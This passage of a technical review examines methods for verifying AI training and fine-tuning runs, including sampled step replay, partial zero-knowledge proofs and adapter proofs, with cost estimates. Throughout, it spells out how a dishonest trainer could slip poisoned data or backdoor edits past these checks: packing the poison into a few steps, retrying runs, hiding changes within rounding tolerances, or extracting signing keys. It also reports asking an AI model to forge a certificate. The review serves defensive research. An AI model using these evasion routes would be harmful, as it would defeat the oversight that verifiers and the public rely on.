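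In this design, a program runs beside the training on the trainer's own machines. Before each step it records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch. After the step it records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash. It then combines this record with secret values to produce a random number, which it uses to decide whether to replay the step. The trainer therefore has to fix the result of each step before it learns whether the program will check it. In the experiments the program replayed 1 percent of steps. The program signs each record, links it to the previous one and changes its signing key after every step.

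The program replays a step using a compiled copy of the update function, whose hash it recorded before training. It limits the copy's size because a trainer could otherwise hide training data in the code. After rerunning the step on the trainer's GPUs, it compares the sketch of the weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with those the trainer's step produced.

The verifier does no training. It needs the starting state, the final model and the record, and it can check the record on a single processor core as the data arrives. It confirms the signatures and the outcome of each replay, and compares the state at the end of each step with the state at the start of the next. The record also lets it look up whether a particular text was used in training.

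### Why the sketch rules out sparse changes

The sketch multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that is much narrower than it is tall:

r = θ · Q

The program then hashes r. If Q had only one column, each row of weights would be reduced to a single weighted sum, and a trainer who changed one weight would have to adjust a second to keep that sum the same. With l columns, the trainer would have to preserve l different sums at once. Because the entries of Q are random, any change that the sketch misses must alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it touches.

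For example, if a row has 2,048 weights and the sketch keeps 1 percent of that width, l is 21, so a hidden change must alter at least 22 weights in the row. A verifier that compares sketches at every link is certain to catch any sparser edit between steps.

The sketch can miss changes spread over many weights. A row of 2,048 weights can change in 2,027 independent ways that preserve its 21 sums, and the sketch would not detect any of them. Liu and Sharma rely on the replays to catch those changes. Undeclared training data would normally change the optimizer state as well as the weights, so a replay of that step would expose it. But if the trainer edits the weights in a way that preserves the sketch and leaves the optimizer state correct, only the check of one random weight can catch the edit.

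They prove a limit on the chance that a false change to the weights in a single step goes undetected. Leaving out a tiny term for broken cryptography, it is

P(undetected) ≤ 1 − p · G / |Θ|

Here p is the replay rate, G is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change of this kind could alter, and |Θ| is the total number of weights. If a hidden change alters 22 weights in a model of 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of detecting it is only about 1 in 9 billion. Even with 100,000 false steps of this kind, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 1 in 90,000.

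This is very weak as a security proof, although a change to 22 weights may not be able to do much harm. The guarantee improves as the trainer alters more weights. If it alters all of them, the program will always detect the change when it replays the step, whichever weight it picks at random. Comparing every weight in the replayed steps would give the same certainty for any change, and the extra work would probably be modest because the program replays only 1 percent of steps.

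The proof also assumes the program confirms that each step starts from exactly the weights the previous step left in memory. The verifier can't confirm this from the sketches if someone has made a dense edit that leaves the sketches unchanged. For the final model, the program records a full hash and a number of randomly chosen weights. The hash is certain to reveal any edit made after it. For an edit made just before it, the verifier has to rely on the sketch and the randomly chosen weights, which would almost certainly reveal a broad edit but might miss a very small one.

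Liu and Sharma tried to defeat the sketch on a 100-million-parameter model. They used an optimizer to search for weights that changed the model's output on chosen texts but preserved the sketch and the model's behaviour on the training texts. They also removed the part of every update that would change the sketch. The sketch still detected every modified model, with a tolerance of one part in 100,000. In exact arithmetic the edits would not have changed the sketch, so small rounding errors probably made them detectable. Rounding errors are a weaker basis for security than a proof, and a more careful attacker might be able to control them.

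### What 1 percent replay catches

Liu and Sharma also tested whether the program detects training on data that differs from what the trainer declared. They replaced, added or removed varying numbers of training sequences. Detection rates closely matched the rates predicted by the sampling formula. An earlier statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has memorised the declared data, couldn't reliably detect added sequences.

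They conclude from these tests that detection is almost certain for any tampering large enough to count as meaningful poisoning, citing Souly and colleagues among their sources for what counts as effective. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run. With 250 false steps, replaying 1 percent of the run catches the trainer 92 percent of the time. If the trainer puts all the poison in four steps, as in the Pythia experiment, replaying 1 percent catches the trainer 4 percent of the time. The claim of near-certain detection therefore holds only if the tampering reaches several hundred steps. The every-step sketch doesn't help, because the trainer can record the sketch of the poisoned weights as the honest result of the step.

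They also argue that a trainer could not simply keep retraining until the program happens to replay no false step. At a replay rate of 1 percent, they say, this would take 100 full training runs on average. But 100 is the average number of steps between replays, not the number of runs a trainer would need. A run with k false steps escapes with probability 0.99^k, so the average number of attempts until one succeeds is

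1 / 0.99^k

A trainer who retries until the checks miss every false step needs an average of 1.04 runs with four false steps, about 12 with 250, and about 100 with 460. A trainer with few false steps would probably succeed on the first attempt. The real protection against retries is a rule that Liu and Sharma assume, under which the verifier registers one attempt for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

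### Costs and the program that everyone has to trust

Liu and Sharma measured the added time and memory on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On their largest model, which had 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. Most of the extra time went on copying the optimizer state out of GPU memory and writing the record. The program starts this copy at every step but waits for it to finish only when it draws the step for replay.

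To save memory, the program doesn't keep the old weights. When it needs them for a replay, it subtracts the latest update from the new weights. Because of floating-point rounding, this doesn't always restore the old weights exactly, so an honest replay could start from slightly different weights. The paper's proof that honest runs always pass doesn't account for this.

A 19 percent computing overhead is acceptable for a research group that wants a certificate, but it is well above the few percent that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think frontier trainers would tolerate. It would add $19 million to a $100 million run. The overhead might fall as a share of much larger runs, or communication among thousands of GPUs might raise it, but nobody has tested the system at that scale.

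The program that records the steps, draws the random numbers and signs the results runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't read the program's secret keys, copy its code or change what it does. Their security proof relies on a cryptographic method for this, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that it ran a given program correctly. To save time, the working system instead uses an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled so that the trainer can't easily understand or modify it. The overhead of 1.19 times is therefore for the obfuscated version. The system described in the security proof has stronger protection and would probably be slower.

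If a trainer extracted the keys, it could sign any record it liked and choose which steps appeared to have passed a replay. Sampling 1 percent of the steps would then offer no protection. Liu and Sharma don't claim that the obfuscation is fully secure, and their software has not had a professional security audit. In a small test, they gave the software to Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a falsified run. It had not succeeded after eight hours, but this is weak evidence about what a company or a state could do with months of work and the ability to inspect the running program.

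For research papers, where a cheat gains a publication and anyone can later try to reproduce the result, that may be good enough. A regulator would need to move the secrets off the trainer's machine. The verifier already receives the record over the network during training, so it could decide at random whether to check each step after receiving it. The trainer would then gain nothing by stealing the program's random numbers. But the verifier would still have to rerun the chosen steps itself or demand a proof of them, because a replay reported by the trainer's machine is only as reliable as the program reporting it.

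## What does proving only some layers or matrix entries show, and what does it cost?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of proving one whole training step at about $14,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so a verifier with a fixed budget can't afford many. The same budget covers more steps if the trainer proves only part of each one, such as a single layer or a few thousand entries of one matrix.

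### Opening part of a step

Each layer of a language model takes in a matrix of activations, with one row per token, multiplies it by several weight matrices and passes the result to the next layer. In the backward pass, each layer receives a gradient from the layer above, calculates the gradient for its own weights and passes another gradient down. A training step is therefore a long series of smaller computations, each with only a few inputs.

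If the trainer commits to the values that pass between these computations, the verifier can ask for a proof of any one computation alone. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer hashes six matrices in every layer: its input, its output, the output of its attention part, and its query, key and value matrices. The verifier can then ask for a proof of a single operation, such as the matrix product that turns the layer's input into queries. It can also ask for a proof of one layer in one direction (forward or backward), a run of neighbouring layers, or the whole step.

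### What a single-layer proof takes on trust

A proof of layer 40 shows that the layer's committed output follows from its committed input and weights. It doesn't show where the input came from, so a trainer could commit to an invented input, run layer 40 correctly on it, and produce a valid proof.

Chaining the layers fixes this. If layer 39's output and layer 40's input share one commitment, an invented input to layer 40 is also a wrong output of layer 39, and a check of layer 39 will fail. The trainer could invent an input for layer 39 as well, but that would make layer 38's output wrong, and so on down to the first layer, whose input is the batch fixed by the dataset commitment. At least one layer's output must therefore be wrong. A verifier who checks every layer will find the error, but one who checks only a few will find it only if they draw a layer with a wrong output.

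*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies this idea to inference, the running of a finished model. It cuts the computation into chunks, and neighbouring chunks share a commitment to the values passed between them. If a provider invents the values at one boundary but leaves the others honest, the chunks on both sides are false. To have only one false chunk, the provider has to compute everything after that boundary honestly from the invented values. The verifier always checks the first and last chunks, which tie the record to the user's prompt and the answer.

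Training has more links to check because a layer depends on activations from the layer below, gradients from the layer above, and weights and optimizer state from the previous step. Jin and colleagues trace these links back to the starting weights, whose hash was public beforehand, and the customer's own data and labels. The trainer can't invent any of these values.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues seems to have a gap in its checks of the backward pass, because all six matrices that the trainer hashes in each layer belong to the forward pass. Yet the paper estimates the work of checking one layer's backward pass as if the trainer had also committed to the gradients at the layer's boundaries, and its small worked example does include those commitments. If the trainer committed to those gradients only after the random draw, it could choose values that pass the check. Hashing one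 more gradient matrix per layer during training would close the gap, adding about 67 megabytes to the 275 that the trainer already hashes. A full-step proof doesn't need this, because it covers the gradient computation from the model's output to the updated weights.

### Checking a sample of entries in a matrix product

Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. Each entry of a product C = A · B is a separate sum:

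C(i, j) = A(i, 1) · B(1, j) + A(i, 2) · B(2, j) + … + A(i, d) · B(d, j)

The verifier can therefore draw some entries at random, and the proof only has to cover those sums. In Llama 3.1 405B, the matrix product that computes the queries for 2,048 tokens has about 33.5 million entries, and each is a sum of 16,384 products. At the estimated 90 constraints per multiply-and-add, one entry takes about 1.5 million constraints, and the 4,605 entries drawn take about 6.8 billion. At the assumed speed, 1,024 GPUs would prove those entries in 7 seconds, compared with fourteen hours for the whole matrix product.

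A sample of 4,605 entries almost never misses a fault that affects at least 1 percent of the entries. If 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, the sample misses them all 1 percent of the time. If 0.01 percent are wrong, it misses them all 63 percent of the time.

Such small faults could matter most in the weights. The largest weight matrices in each layer have about 872 million entries apiece. If the verifier checks the update to one of these matrices by drawing 4,605 entries at random, a trainer who alters 130,000 of its weights will pass about half the time, even when the verifier has picked the altered step and layer. Nobody has shown whether an edit of that size could plant a useful behaviour in a model this large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list finding the smallest exploitable fault as an open problem.

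The verifier checks attention less thoroughly because the fast software for it never writes its intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. The trainer therefore can't commit to those results, and the proof has to recompute a long calculation for each entry the verifier checks. To limit this computation, the verifier samples only 500 entries of the attention output. A sample of that size misses a fault affecting 1 percent of entries about 0.7 percent of the time, and a fault affecting 0.1 percent of entries about 61 percent of the time.

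### Why the fast test for matrix products fails

There is a much better test for exact numbers, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

A · (B · r) = C · r

This check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying two matrices once. For the query product above, that takes about 335 million multiplications instead of 550 billion. If even one entry of C is wrong, the chance that the two sides still agree is at most 1/p in arithmetic modulo a prime p. These proofs use a p of about two billion.

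When C is correct, the test needs both sides to be exactly equal, but rounding can make them differ. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits. Let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (9.5, 0.7) and (0.4, 0). Then C is (9.9, 0.7), with no rounding. Take r = (1, 1). The right-hand side is 9.9 + 0.7 = 10.6, which rounds to 11. On the left, the entries of B · r are 10.2 and 0.4, and the first rounds to 10. Multiplying by A adds them to get 10.4, which rounds to 10, so the test would reject a correct product.

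If the check allowed a small difference, honest products would pass, but a dishonest trainer could hide changes within the allowance. Nobody has worked out a limit for this arithmetic that reliably separates honest products from altered ones. The numbers could instead be converted to exact integers, but these would be too large for the proof system, which would have to split each one into pieces and do about 121 times as much work per operation. The exact product would also differ from the GPU's rounded one, so the proof would need a second pass to check the rounding.

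Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think recent work on proofs that tolerate small errors may eventually cut the main overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. The test would also work directly for training in 8-bit integers with exact sums. No leading model is trained entirely that way, although the reproducible Open-1B used 8-bit integers for much of its computation.

### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

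Most proof systems convert a model to fixed-point numbers, and Lim and Yong measured how much this can change its behaviour. After they fixed a severe fault in the conversion, their fixed-point model chose the same next token as the floating-point version at about 85 percent of 334,705 positions in a test text. A proof about the converted model is therefore little evidence of exactly what the original would have done.

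Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove the floating-point operations themselves by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are all whole numbers, and using constraints to force each result to round exactly as the GPU rounds it. For activation functions in 16-bit arithmetic, which have only 65,536 possible inputs, they would look up each result in a complete table. GPU models round differently, so each would for now need its own hand-written constraints.

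Even if the proofs are perfect, the trainer makes all the commitments and might produce a consistent record of a computation that never ran on its cluster. The network device whose fingerprints go into the chain of commitments guards against this because the trainer doesn't control it. The verifier would install it on the cables that carry data between the servers during every step. When the verifier samples a value that travelled between servers, the proof must show that the value appears under both the trainer's hash and the device's hash. This would add less than 5 percent to the work of proving a step. A network card with signed firmware could do the same job sooner, but the verifier would have to trust the card and its supplier.

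The device can't observe traffic between GPUs inside one server, which carries much of the data when a layer is split across eight GPUs. It observes other traffic only as packets, which are hard to match to the matrices the trainer has committed to. NVIDIA's communication library arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and it often sends partial sums that correspond to none of those matrices. The team calls this matching the central open engineering problem of this part of the design.

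The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. For these models, the trainer would also have to commit to the choice of sub-networks for each token and prove those choices. The paper estimates that a working prototype could exist within about three years.

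### What the checks would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of narrow and deep checks for a run of 100,000 steps at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. They price it at $2 per GPU-hour.

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Price each | Number in the mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | up to 20 seconds | about $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | about $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
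| Six neighbouring layers in one direction | 11 minutes | about $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 hours | about $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |
| Whole mix | | | 10,610 | $326,000 |

The mix costs about a third of a percent of a $100 million training run. The 1,000 full-step proofs needed for the paper's strongest detection figure, 4.3 in 100,000, would cost about $14 million. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training.

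How well the low-compute mix works depends on how much of each false step is wrong. A layer has seven weight matrices, and each takes part in one forward and two backward products, so there are 21 products per layer and 2,646 per step. The table assumes that 1 percent of the steps are false, that the verifier draws its checks evenly over all these products, and that any check covering a wrong product finds the fault.

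| Audit | Proving cost | Everything wrong in each false step | One layer wrong | One product wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested mix | $326,000 | virtually 100% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 full steps | $14 million | 99.996% | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| All 100,000 steps | $1.4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mix of full-step and partial proofs is very effective for the amount of proving it requires when a trainer fabricates whole steps. If a trainer instead alters one product in each of 1,000 steps, the mix has a 17 percent chance of catching it, and more than half of that chance comes from the ten full-step proofs.

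Instead of checking 1,000 full steps, the verifier could spend the $14 million on about 117,000 checks scattered over the run, each covering one layer's forward and backward passes. These would do about as well as the full-step checks against a trainer who falsifies one layer in each of 1,000 steps, and better against broader faults. But they would fall on about 69,000 different steps, and the trainer would have to rerun part of each to recover the values it needs.

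The estimates leave out the cost of these reruns. Even the suggested mix involves about 10,000 different steps, and rerunning all of them in full would repeat a tenth of the training and cost about $10 million. The real cost is probably much lower, because checking a layer's output requires only the relevant tokens. Checking a weight's gradient, however, requires the whole batch, since the gradient is a sum over every token in it.

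The estimated price of a full step is probably too low for the same reason. It assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens, while Hu and colleagues trained a model a hundredth of this size on batches of about 786,000 tokens. If the verifier still drew 4,605 entries from each matrix, a full-step proof for a batch that large would cost about twelve times as much, or roughly $170,000, and 1,000 of them would cost more than the training run. The verifier could check a small part of the batch instead, but that would not verify the full step.

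None of these prices comes from a working system. According to the paper, its assumed proving speed may be optimistic, and one multiply-and-add could take 50 to 150 constraints. With 150 constraints and half the assumed speed, every price would be a little over three times as high.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much sampling entries saves. It puts the saving at about a hundred-thousand-fold and then at about 82,000-fold, but its own totals, 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints per step without sampling and 2.6 × 10¹³ with it, give about 211,000-fold. The larger total also looks wrong. Multiplying out the matrix sizes the paper lists gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, which makes the saving roughly 8,500-fold. The prices above are unaffected because they use the smaller total, which matches the paper's list. Even with 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, proving one step without sampling would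 cost about $125 million, more than the whole training run.

Lim and Yong measured partial proofs, though for inference and in fixed-point arithmetic. They split one run of Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, into 163 chunks and proved five: the two ends and three random ones. Proving took 21 minutes on a single machine with two terabytes of memory, and verification took 46 seconds. If one of the 161 chunks between the ends had been false, the random sample would have had a 1.9 percent chance of including it. With a smaller model, proving 7 of 47 chunks (15 percent) took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all of them, so proving time falls more slowly than the number of chunks proved.

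They also measured how quickly a provider could search for a lucky draw if the draw depended only on the provider's own commitments. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model.

### Recomputing blocks instead of proving them

Jin and colleagues' scheme for auditing cloud fine-tuning also samples layers and steps together, but it recomputes the chosen blocks in a protected area of the provider's processor instead of generating proofs for them. The customer never sees the weights.

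Larger blocks slow training less but take longer to check. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on 2,048 examples. With blocks of two layers by four steps, hashing and storing the boundary values made training 28 percent slower, and recomputing one block took 30 seconds. With blocks of four layers by sixteen steps, training was only 11 percent slower, but recomputing a block took 122 seconds. These runs used a simple optimizer that stores little between steps. Switching to AdamW, a common variant of Adam, raised the slowdown for Llama 3.1 8B from 21 to 33 percent.

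Checking is slower than training because the protected area runs on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The whole Llama job took about a minute without recording. Recomputing one block of four layers by eight steps takes 48 seconds, and the team's detection figures imply about 136 blocks, so recomputing them all would take about 1.8 hours. A 5 percent sample would take about five and a half minutes, or less if the customer spreads the blocks over several machines. The provider also has to store 146 gigabytes for this small job.

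The team calculated how often a customer would catch different kinds of cheating in the Llama job.

| What the provider does | Share of blocks recomputed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Poisons a tenth of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons a tenth of the examples | 10%, all at the input layers | 97.8% |
| Replaces every layer during one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
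| Changes a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The 10 percent in the third row is a share of all the blocks in the run. The row's favorable figures are consistent only if the customer does all of that checking on input-layer blocks, which covers about 85 percent of them. The last row shows the opposite case, a fault in a single block. The chance of catching it equals the chance of recomputing that block, so a 50 percent chance requires nearly an hour of checking for about a minute of training.

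These results come from the sampling formula, which assumes that recomputing a false block always exposes it. The team tested this assumption with two published methods for planting a backdoor by editing a model's weights. Each edit changed layers 7 to 10, which lay in two blocks. Recomputing those blocks revealed differences far larger than rounding could explain.

The ordinary processor rounds differently from the GPU, so the scheme has to accept small differences between their results. To test whether harmful changes could pass as rounding differences, the team searched for the smallest changes that would make a model misbehave. Harmful changes to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. During inference with 16-bit numbers, harmful changes to the activations could be as small as the rounding differences, so no tolerance could separate the two. With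 32-bit numbers, there was a wide margin between them. The training experiments also compared activations and used 16-bit numbers, but the team didn't test whether small changes to the activations could add up over many steps to produce a harmful model.

### Choosing which layers to check

If some layers affect the model's output more than others, a verifier might check those first. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) ranks layers by their Fisher information, which measures how much small changes in a layer's weights affect the model's predictions. The top-ranked half of GPT-2's layers accounted for 64.7 percent of the model's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3 percent for a random half. Across three models, the average gain was 9.6 percentage points. Wang presents the ranking as a way to save effort and says that full security still requires a proof of every layer. The ranking also works only if the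 provider can't tell which layers the verifier will choose, but a provider who has the weights can calculate the same ranking.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) tests the case where the provider knows which layers will be checked. A fixed choice of layers missed every change that the provider deliberately placed elsewhere. Only about 4 percent of those changes altered the model's output, but a provider who can try many changes needs only one that works. The paper proposes mixing in some random choices, as a verifier of steps can. If the ranked choice gets weight γ, and a purely random choice would check any given layer with probability c, then every layer has at least a (1 − γ) · c chance of being checked. For example, if a verifier can check 8 of 32 layers and gives the two methods equal weight, every layer has at least a 12.5 percent chance of being checked.

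Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, spread the checks over all the layers instead. They first tried checking one random neuron, meaning one entry of one layer's output, but this often failed to detect that a provider had secretly run a different model, because the mismatches usually appeared only in the late layers. They therefore start from a random neuron in the output and work back to the input, checking one neuron in each layer against everything that feeds into it. Opening such a path takes the provider milliseconds, whereas full proofs take minutes. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitute model that behaved very differently from the declared one. The check reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof.

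All three papers study inference, where the concern is usually that the provider has swapped the whole model for a cheaper one. A path check would be weak against a trainer who alters a few entries in one layer during one step, since almost every path would miss them. Ranking layers by sensitivity could also mislead a verifier of training, because it measures how much each layer affects the model's ordinary predictions, which a backdoor is meant to leave unchanged. The edits that Jin and colleagues tested needed only four neighbouring layers in the first half of the model. Until someone tests rankings on training steps, checking all layers at equal rates is safer.

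## What does a proof of only the final fine-tuning stage, or only the finished model, show?

If proving every step of a long training run is impractical, a trainer might still be able to prove every step of a shorter one, such as fine-tuning. Another option is to prove something about only the finished weights.

### Why the last stage is cheaper to prove

A pre-training run may have 100,000 steps or more, each on hundreds of thousands of tokens. A fine-tuning job may have only a few thousand steps on much smaller batches. Low-rank adapters also reduce the number of weights that change. The trainer leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

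W′ = W + B · A

If W is 5,120 by 5,120, it has about 26 million weights. If B and A are eight numbers wide (rank 8), they have about 82,000 weights between them. Putting one adapter in each of 40 layers gives a 13-billion-weight model about 3.3 million trained weights.

When the base model is frozen, the trainer can commit to it once, whereas in pre-training it needs a new commitment to every weight after every step. The trainer also doesn't need gradients for the frozen matrices. Each weight matrix normally takes part in three large products per step, one of which is used only to update that matrix, so freezing the base removes up to a third of these products.

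The other two-thirds remain, because every example still has to pass through all the frozen layers, and the error still has to travel back from the output to the lowest adapter. A mistake in any frozen layer would give the adapters wrong gradients, so a complete proof has to cover those layers too, and the computation it needs grows with the size of the base model.

Small adapters also solve much of the storage problem. At 32-bit precision, 3.3 million weights take up about 13 megabytes, or about 39 megabytes with Adam's two running averages. A trainer could save the full adapter state after each of 3,750 steps in under 150 gigabytes.

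### Proving each adapter step

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the system now called VeriLoRA. It proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for adapters on one matrix per layer, the one that produces the attention values. The verifier does not see the base weights, the adapters or the training data.

Because VeriLoRA uses fixed-point numbers, it can check matrix products with a random test related to Freivalds'. For functions that aren't additions or multiplications, it uses public tables of 65,536 rows. The trainer first commits to an input z and its claimed output g. The verifier then picks a random number α, and the trainer proves that z + α·g appears in a table built from the correct pairs. A wrong output is extremely unlikely to match a row. The softmax function in attention needs exponentials over too wide a range for one table, so VeriLoRA splits each input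 into five digits, looks up an exponential for each and multiplies the results. This works because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

VeriLoRA's update rule is plain gradient descent, with no running averages. Fine-tuning jobs commonly use AdamW, which does keep running averages, so a customer who wants a VeriLoRA proof would have to accept a different optimizer. The published protocol also doesn't prove how the trainer chose each batch. A verifier learns that the trainer computed the updates correctly on some hidden examples, but needs another mechanism to check that those examples came from the agreed dataset.

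VeriLoRA's proving times ranged from 122 seconds per step for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 249 seconds for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. These steps each trained on only one example. Real batches are larger, and each example needs its own passes through the network.

The commitments took a further 156 seconds for the smaller model and 554 for the larger. According to the paper, they cover the intermediate values, which change at every step, so the trainer may have to repeat at least part of this work each time. The table scales these figures up to a modest job of 10,000 examples with three passes through the data. It assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples and uses Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

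| Model | Proving only, on one GPU | Proving plus commitments for every example | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 42 days | 97 days | $2,000 to $4,600 |
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 87 days | 279 days | $4,200 to $13,400 |

Because the adapter states are small enough to store, a hundred GPUs could prove different steps at the same time and finish the larger job in one to three days. This design helps the verifier less, because VeriLoRA outputs a separate set of proofs for each step. Checking one set takes up to 3.7 seconds, so checking 30,000 sets would take up to about 31 hours.

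Sampling would reduce both costs. With eight examples per batch, the job has 3,750 steps, and if 1 percent of them were false, proving a random 300 would catch the trainer at least 95 percent of the time. For OPT-13B that takes about a week on one GPU, or $330, not counting commitments. But 50 poisoned examples, about as few as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, would fit in seven batches, and a sample of 300 steps would miss all seven more than half the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor would work with the poisoned examples packed into so few batches, but a customer worried about one has a good reason to pay for proofs of every step.

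### Tying each batch to a data policy

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice of data directly. In its system, VFT, the trainer publishes three hashes before training. The first fixes the starting weights. The second is the Merkle root of the dataset, which stores each example with its source, its licence and the version of the code that prepared it. The third covers a manifest of the permitted sources and licences, the optimizer settings, the adapter sizes and the allowed rounding errors.

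The trainer can draw batches from a public seed, so that anyone can recompute which examples belong in each step. It can also keep the choice secret and prove in zero knowledge that each example has a valid path to the Merkle root. Keeping the choice secret made proving about 6 percent slower.

The manifest can also limit how often the trainer uses certain kinds of data. One policy that Akgül and colleagues tested allows at most 600 medical examples per epoch. The trainer keeps a hidden running count for each category and proves at the end of the epoch that no count exceeds its limit. The verifier learns that the limits held without learning which examples the trainer used. The proof relies on the dataset's category and licence labels, which the trainer may have written.

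Unlike VeriLoRA, VFT covers the AdamW update, including its running averages. It combines the step proofs into one for the whole run. Combining 10,000 of them took about nine minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than a fifth of a second. The approximations made the models slightly worse, with perplexity 2 to 3 percent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

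Proving each step took 16.8 seconds for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for a rank-16 adapter, on examples of 2,048 tokens. The experiments used 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which makes 3,125 steps per epoch. Proving a full epoch would take about 15 hours at rank 8 and 27 hours at rank 16. But the paper elsewhere describes an epoch as 10,000 steps, which would take about 47 hours at rank 8 and 87 hours at rank 16.

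These timings are somewhat suspect, even apart from the missing model size. If a step covers 64 examples, VFT needs less than a hundredth of the GPU time per example that VeriLoRA needs for a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper's formula for the size of the proof counts the adapters and the attention calculations but has no term for the other frozen layers. The paper's worked example, with one attention block, has a few million constraints per step. For comparison, in a model with 4,096 values per token, a single layer's activations for one 2,048-token example contain 8.4 million values. Either the base model was small or the proof leaves out some of the frozen computation.

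The allowed rounding error is another weak point. Because the proof uses fixed-point numbers and an approximate softmax, it doesn't require each new weight to equal the exact result of the update. It accepts any value within a tolerance:

tolerance = softmax error + fixed-point error

The default softmax error is 0.003. AdamW typically moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which for adapters is commonly around 0.0001. If the system applies the formula as written, the tolerance is about 30 times the size of an honest update, so a trainer could leave the adapters unchanged and still pass. Akgül and colleagues may intend a smaller, rescaled tolerance for the weights, but the formula doesn't include one.

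They argue that a trainer can't exploit the tolerance because the proof enforces it at every step and links the steps by hashes. As with a tolerance in replay, this limits the error per step but not the total. In their tests, the proof rejected runs with an altered learning rate or momentum setting, but those settings are constants in the manifest, so the tests don't show what a trainer could do within the tolerance.

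### The base model is only a hash

If the proof system is sound and covers the whole step, a complete fine-tuning proof shows that applying the declared procedure to examples from the committed dataset turns the weights with one given hash into the weights with another, up to the allowed rounding.

A proof of only the fine-tuning stage starts from the base model's weights and doesn't cover how they were trained. If the base is an open model, the verifier can download it and compute the hash itself to confirm which model the trainer started from. If the base is private, the hash identifies a file that the verifier has never seen. VeriLoRA hides the base weights by design, so the verifier would need some other proof that the hidden base matches a known model.

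A trainer can use this gap to hide almost any amount of training. It could train on forbidden data, declare the result its base model, and then run a short, honest fine-tuning stage. A proof of every step in that stage would be valid, but it would not make the earlier training any more likely to be discovered.

Clean fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor planted in an earlier stage. The strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training, and a valid proof of those stages would not have revealed it.

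To cover the whole training run, the verifier also has to check the base model's training record and confirm that the record's last hash equals the starting hash of the fine-tuning proof. The combined claim is only as strong as its weaker part. If the verifier only sampled the pre-training steps, a perfect proof of the fine-tuning would not make the verifier more likely to catch a false pre-training step.

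The proof also covers only the run the trainer chose to submit. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so a trainer could repeat it a hundred times with different data orders or settings and keep the result it likes best. If one run in a hundred has some unusual property by chance, a hundred attempts will produce at least one such model 63 percent of the time. The compute needed for proving doesn't discourage this, because the trainer needs to prove only the run it keeps. Drawing the seed from outside randomness and registering each attempt, as SciCheck does for scientists' runs, would limit the trainer's ability to pick a favorable run.

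Training after the proof is easier to detect if the trainer releases the weights, because anyone can hash them and compare the result with the hash at the end of the proof. Users who can reach the model only through the trainer's servers can't do this. The trainer could fine-tune the model again, add another adapter or run a different model, and the original proof would still be valid, but for weights no longer in use. Users would need separate evidence of which model produced the answers.

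### Proving a fact about the finished weights

A verifier who already trusts the base model may care less about the fine-tuning steps than about how much the model changed. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes certificates showing that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only in permitted ways. A policy might limit the total size of the change, its rank, or the number of weights that differ.

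For example, if the trainer claims to have used rank-8 adapters, it can prove that the change to each matrix is the product of a matrix with eight columns and a matrix with eight rows. The size of this statement doesn't depend on how many steps the trainer took. The proof would rule out a wholesale replacement of the model, which may be some customers' main fear. But it wouldn't show that the permitted change came from the declared data, and even small changes can be harmful, like the four-layer backdoor edits that Jin and colleagues tested.

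Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, instead prove how well the finished model performs. The auditor, who plays the role of verifier, chooses an objective, such as the average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable results. The trainer commits to its weights θ. Only then does the auditor choose a set of texts S, and the trainer proves that

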